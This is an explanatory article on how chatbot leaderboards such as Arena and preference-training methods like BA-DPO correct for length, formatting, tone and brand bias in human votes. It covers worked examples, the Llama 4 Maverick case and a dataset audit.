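To calculate z, LMSYS takes the difference between the two responses and divides it by their total:

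z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

The method then rescales the result so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional to the answers' length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a z of about 0.02 before rescaling when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The formula is cruder for formatting, because a response with one header gets the same maximum value as a response with ten when the other response has none.

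Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, are compared in 1,000 battles. Alder's response is longer in 800 of them, where z is 1, and shorter in 200, where z is −1. Alder wins 60% of the 800 and 40% of the 200, for a total of 560 wins, which would ordinarily put it 42 rating points ahead. But the longer response wins 60% of the time regardless of which model wrote it, so style control sets g to 0.405 and gives both models the same score.

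The calculation depends on the 200 battles in which Alder wrote less. If Alder's responses were always longer than Birch's by the same proportion, votes between the two could not separate the effect of length from Alder's quality, however many votes there were, and the estimate of g would have to come from other models' battles.

### What Arena's votes showed

LMSYS fitted the model with length and formatting together, and then with each alone.

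| Feature | Both | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the rescaling is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 0.249 in log-odds, equivalent to about 43 rating points or a 56% chance of beating an equally good model. The same increase in lists adds about 5 points. The effect of lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the calculation, probably because longer answers contain more lists.

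The adjustment changed some models' ranks a great deal. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
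| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most, which fits the complaint that GPT-4o mini had ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its table keeps that model in sixth place overall. Several models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so small changes in score could move them many places.

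Arena later added emojis and tone to its style adjustment. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates are raw, so they also reflect any tendency of stronger models to be more cheerful. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

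A single coefficient can hide opposite effects in different conversations. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to some visitors asking a chatbot to insult them as a joke and being disappointed by a polite answer. Style also affects votes differently on Arena's search leaderboard, where models answer using web results. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena therefore returned that leaderboard to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 while it studied the problem.

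Arena has published the code behind its rankings, including its style-control extension, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains. Other leaderboards use similar adjustments. Showdown, from the data-labeling company Scale AI, controls for a response's length, formatting and loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

Arena also removes suspect votes before it calculates the ratings. Since July 2025, a language model has flagged conversations in which the visitor tries to make a chatbot reveal its identity, for example by asking its name. These account for less than 4% of votes. A filter added in September 2025 drops voters with statistically unusual voting patterns.

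Any remaining bias can spread beyond the leaderboard. In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEvals, which, according to the company's *Product Changelog*, ranks models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences.

### A model tuned to please voters

Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a company adapting a model to Arena's voters. When Meta launched it in April 2025, the company's head of generative AI advertised a leaderboard score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" (announcement quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*). People who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

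After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's experimental model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the battles, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth under style control, while the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

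Style control lowered the model by three places, a small correction compared with the 30 places that separated the two versions. The tuning may have worked through tone, emojis and other habits that the four original features don't measure, which would fit the model's further fall when Arena controlled for sentiment. The versions may also have differed in answer quality, and ranks alone can't show how much each explanation contributed.

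Better blinding would not have helped, because Meta's tuning worked whether or not voters knew whose model it was. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that developers of closed models can tailor a model to Arena more easily because they get more of the site's data. Arena now requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

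### Why favoritism toward a brand survives the adjustment

Suppose raters give model i a bonus k_i because of who made it, and that the bonus is the same in every battle. The log-odds are then

(b_i + k_i) − (b_j + k_j) + g × z

The two parts of each bracket always appear as a sum, so fitting the scores gives only b_i + k_i for each model, which is then reported as the model's strength. More votes make the estimate of this sum more precise but don't separate its parts. Controlling for length doesn't separate them either, because Alder gets the bonus whether its response is long or short.

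The next table gives two explanations for the same 1,000 battles. As before, Alder's response is longer in 800 of them, and length has an effect of 0.405.

| | Alder is better | Raters favor Alder's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's lead in quality | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bonus for the brand | 0 | 0.20 |
| Alder's win rate when its response is longer | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Alder's win rate when its response is shorter | 44.9% | 44.9% |
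| Lead under the ordinary formula | 76 points | 76 points |
| Lead under style control | 35 points | 35 points |

Style control correctly removes the effect of length in both cases. The remaining 35 points are deserved in only one of them, even though the votes could be identical in both.

In practice the bonus will vary, since raters recognize some responses and not others. If they recognize Alder mainly by its headers, the bonus will rise and fall with the headers, and style control may absorb some of it. But g applies to every model, so if headers win votes only for Alder, the other models' battles will pull g toward zero and most of the bonus will stay in Alder's score. If g does absorb part of the bonus, the ranking will also deduct that part from other companies' models that use headers.

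If enough raters have judged the same comparisons, knowing who cast each vote makes it possible to measure the differences between raters' biases, but not their average bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove this in *BA-DPO* for raters who each have their own bias toward some attribute of a response, such as its length. Applied to brands, the votes might show that Maria favors Alder more than Ines does, but they can't show whether Maria is biased toward Alder, Ines is biased against it, or both. This is because raising everyone's bias toward Alder and lowering Alder's quality by the same amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged.

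### Data that would separate brand from quality

Researchers can estimate a brand's effect only if the same model appears both with and without that brand. Arena has had such a case since March 2026, when it began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation, and also if they appeared on the left. In May, Arena added a term for each effect to its rating formula.

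We can estimate the company term because a given Claude model sometimes follows a conversation with another Claude model and sometimes one with Gemini. Its quality is the same in both cases, so the difference in its results measures the advantage of following a model from the same company. Arena doesn't say what causes this advantage. Voters may recognize a familiar style, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that another of the company's models began. The term captures only this extra advantage, so if voters favor Claude in every battle, that preference still counts toward its score.

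Reports of recognition would cover ordinary battles. Let t be 1 for a response that the rater attributes to Alder's maker and 0 for any other. The formula becomes

ln [ P / (1 − P) ] = b_i − b_j + g × z + d × (t_i − t_j)

where d is the effect of the belief. Suppose raters attribute Alder's response to its maker in 400 of 1,000 battles with Birch and name no one in the rest. Alder wins 60% of the 400 and half of the other 600. Leaving length aside, the fit gives d = 0.405 and equal scores for the two models, so it blames Alder's whole lead of 28 points on recognition. This is correct only if the recognized responses were no better than the others. As with guesses in a blinding check, raters may attribute a response to Alder because they like it, and then d will count some of Alder's merit as bias.

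Randomly assigned source labels avoid that problem because the rater doesn't choose them. Suppose Alder's response wins 60% of the time under true labels and 45% when the labels are swapped. In log-odds, these are 0.405 and −0.201. Their average, 0.102 (about 18 rating points), is Alder's lead without the effect of the names. Half their difference, 0.303 (about 53 points), is the effect of the names.

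The effect would be only a fraction as large for anonymous voters. If the share of battles in which they recognize Alder is 15 percentage points higher than the share in which they mistake Birch for it, Alder's name adds roughly 0.15 × 53 = 8 points, which a leaderboard could subtract. This correction assumes that raters believe the labels and that a printed name affects them as much as their own guess does. Leaderboards could run such a test on a small share of their traffic, and would need to repeat it as companies' reputations changed.

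### An audit in which the source predicted the labels

Researchers can also look for source effects in a finished dataset by checking how well the source alone predicts the labels. In *Style over Substance* (July 2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues did this for EmoPrefer, a benchmark about emotions in video. Annotators watched a clip and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The benchmark tests whether AI judges can predict those choices, on the assumption that a judge must understand the video to do so.

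The larger version of the dataset has 2,096 pairs, each labeled by one annotator. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and each pair contains descriptions from two different systems. The team dropped 471 pairs that annotators had called equal and tested various ways of predicting the other 1,625 labels. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and random guessing gets about 50.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs won by the usual loser |
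|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and source | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge, text, video and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Text reward model after decorrelation | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Text, video and audio reward model after decorrelation | 46.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 |

A simple formula that used only the descriptions' length and which systems had written them did as well as 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the task. The difference between their scores, 65.8 and 66.8, is well within the margin of error. A judge that read only the text scored 66.5, so video and sound added nothing detectable, which is a serious problem for a test of understanding emotions in video.

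The annotators weren't told the sources, but the text was enough to identify them. A classifier using word counts identified the right system 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Knowing the source helped predict the annotators' preferences because the systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Length didn't explain this range, since the wordiest system won only 63% of its pairs. A rule that always picked the system with the higher win rate agreed with the annotators on 66% of pairs.

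The team confirmed that the simple formulas relied on identity. Shuffling the source names lowered the source-only formula's score to 47.3. For the formula that used both length and source, swapping the two names in each test pair changed its choice in 45% of pairs, while swapping the lengths changed it in 32%.

The trained judges picked the usual winner in 63% to 80% of the 552 pairs where the annotator had preferred the usual loser. AI judges with no training on these labels did much the same. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 64.3 overall and picked the usual winner in 64% of those pairs.

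Finally, the researchers trained reward models that gave each description separate scores for content, length and the source's usual win rate. Training penalized any correlation between the content score and the other two, a step called decorrelation. The researchers then discarded the length and source scores and judged the pairs on content alone. Their accuracy was close to chance, as the last two rows of the table show.

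### Why the audit isn't evidence of recognition

The audit doesn't show that annotators recognized a system or cared which one had written a description. The classifier with 99.5% accuracy was trained on these systems' texts, and nobody asked the annotators to guess. An honest annotator would also produce a win rate of 79% if one system described emotions better than the others. Model names help predict the winner on any useful leaderboard, because a ranking requires some models to win more often than others.

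The poor scores on the 552 pairs are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because they depend on how often a single annotator makes mistakes. If the usual winner's description really is better in 90% of pairs, and annotators choose the wrong one 30% of the time, the labels will follow the usual winner in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of pairs, the same figure as in EmoPrefer. Most of the other 34% of labels will be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with only 21% of the labels in that 34%, about the same as the text judge's score of 20.4. These error rates are invented, but the example shows that an accurate judge can look biased on such pairs.

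Decorrelation has a similar weakness. If one system is better at reading faces, its quality correlates with its win rate, and the penalty removes both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real quality differences. They conclude only that a judge can reach the current scores without checking either description against the video.

Their recommendations include balancing the pairs so that each system wins as often as it loses against every other, matching response lengths, collecting several labels per pair, and reporting separate results for pairs won by the system that usually loses. Balancing makes sense for testing judges, but on a leaderboard it would erase the ranking by removing the differences in win rates that the leaderboard is meant to measure.

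### Corrections during training

Developers can also correct for style while training a model on preference labels. The BA-DPO method by Ferrara and colleagues modifies DPO by adding a bias term for each annotator:

ln [ P / (1 − P) ] = r_1 − r_2 + u × (a_1 − a_2)

Here r is the quality of a response, a is 1 if the response has an attribute the developer named in advance, and u is the annotator's bias toward that attribute. If an annotator prefers a long response, the bias term can account for part of the choice, so the chatbot learns less from that choice. The developer discards the bias terms after training.

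Tests of BA-DPO used MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO made a small model's answers 33% longer, from 289 tokens to 385. BA-DPO removed about half of that increase and had a similar effect on a larger model.

A better test checks whether the trained chatbot still relies on length to predict the annotators' choices. With DPO, the small model predicted labels 13 percentage points better when the two responses differed greatly in length than when they didn't. BA-DPO cut this gap to 2 points or less. In the larger model, it cut the gap from about 10 points to between 3 and 5. Results for formatting were similar.

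An older correction designed only for length removed 77% to 89% of DPO's extra tokens but overcorrected, leaving the models with a preference for shorter answers. At its originally published strength, it shrank the small model's answers to 138 tokens and increased their use of formatting. Correcting only for length may therefore increase other stylistic features that annotators like. BA-DPO has a similar problem because it leaves in place any bias that the developer hasn't named.

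*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a trained reward model by changing only its last layer, which produces the score. It finds the direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to an attribute such as length or confidence, and reduces that direction's weight in the score. For a new dataset, it picks the attributes that seem to affect the scores most, without using the human labels.

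One of their tests uses Arena votes on pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. Five reward models predicted the votes correctly 33% of the time on average before the correction and 51% after it. Random guessing would get 50%, so on average the corrected models stopped following style in the wrong direction but did not become good at finding what voters had preferred. Individual corrected models ranged from 40% to 70%. Because the test includes only such conflicts, it also can't show how the correction affects ordinary pairs, where style and quality often agree.

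### When style is part of the quality

The main objection to all these adjustments is that they may penalize good writing, since length and layout can help make an answer useful. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A regression then attributes votes to length when voters were responding to the reasoning.

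In the first example, style control removed Alder's 42-point lead because longer responses won 60% of the time. That correction makes sense for a ranking of accuracy if longer responses won because readers like long answers, but it removes a real advantage if Alder and Birch both write more when they have more to say. The lengths and votes are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

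A leaderboard could measure the effect of formatting with a randomized trial. It would show one group of voters a response with its headers and bold text, show another group the same words without them, and compare the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials for length as well as formatting. Length is harder to test because adding or cutting words usually changes the answer's content.

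Even a perfect trial would measure only how much formatting affects votes, and someone would still have to decide whether that effect should count. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation, and Ferrara and colleagues call it a normative decision that can't be made from the labels. A person choosing a chatbot for daily use may reasonably want the ordinary ranking, in which Claude 3 Opus was 16th. Someone who plans to strip the formatting and feed the answers to another program would learn more from the style-controlled ranking, in which it was 10th.

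The case for correction is stronger in training than in ranking. DPO training on annotators' choices made the small model's answers a third longer, although annotators who picked the longer of two answers were not asking for every future answer to be longer.
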